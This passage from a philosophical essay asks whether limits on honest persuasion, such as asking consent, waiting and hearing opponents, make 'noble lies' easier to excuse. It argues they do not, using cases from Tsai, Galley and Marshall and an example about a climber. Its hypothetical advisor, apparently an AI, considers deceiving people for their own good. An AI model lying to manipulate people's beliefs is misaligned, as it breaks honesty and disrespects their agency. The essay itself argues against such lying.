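### Whether the limits make lying easier to excuse

Each of these limits reduces the number of people an honest advisor can persuade. Suppose it could persuade 98 people in 100 without them, but only 85 if it asks permission, waits a week and lets an opponent speak. A defender of noble lies might say that every acceptable honest method has failed with the 13 people it no longer persuades, so a lie is necessary after all.

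This doesn't follow from the necessity condition as it stands, because an honest course that would persuade those 13 people exists and the advisor has declined to take it. The defender has to change the condition so that a lie is excusable if no *permissible* honest course would work. The change is reasonable enough, since it would be odd to require someone to badger a grieving widow for an hour before telling her a kind lie. But the lie then has to be permissible too, and most objections to overpowering honesty apply more strongly to lying.

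Peter distrusts Claire's judgment, but he does give her something true to reason about. If he had told her that the philosophy departments had withdrawn their offers, she would have had no real choice to consider. An honest advisor can ask for consent before it argues, but a liar can't ask people to agree to a particular lie without revealing it. Anna keeps some true facts from Bob, while a liar usually has to hide the truth and invent a replacement. A week's delay and a capable opponent make the honest advisor somewhat less successful, but they may expose a lie completely. Invented evidence can also support false conclusions as easily as true ones.

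An undetected lie avoids one of Tsai's complaints, because people can't feel insulted by distrust they never notice. But Galley describes a professor, David, who meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress planning to refuse all vaccines for her child. He decides she can't weigh the evidence, so he says nothing. Galley thinks he treats her paternalistically, even though she never finds out. Someone who lied to her for the child's sake would share David's low opinion of her and also act on it.

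The best argument for lying is that a lie can be much less intrusive than honest persuasion. Suppose an advisor wants to keep a proud old climber off a dangerous ridge tomorrow. It could falsely tell him that the road is closed. Or it could spend an hour proving to him, accurately and irresistibly, that he is no longer a competent climber and that his friends have been covering for him for years. Some people in his position would prefer the lie. But the advisor could instead tell him that the ridge is icy and that he might well die there, then leave the decision to him. If he goes anyway, he is risking mainly his own life. A noble lie is rarely as small as the lie about the road, because it has to shape what a whole population believes, often for years.

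Marshall accepts that good consequences may sometimes justify lying to persuade someone, but thinks the liar may still owe that person an apology. Apologising for a lie means admitting it, so an advisor who has lied must wait until they no longer need anyone to believe the lie, while one who has only argued too hard can apologise the next day.
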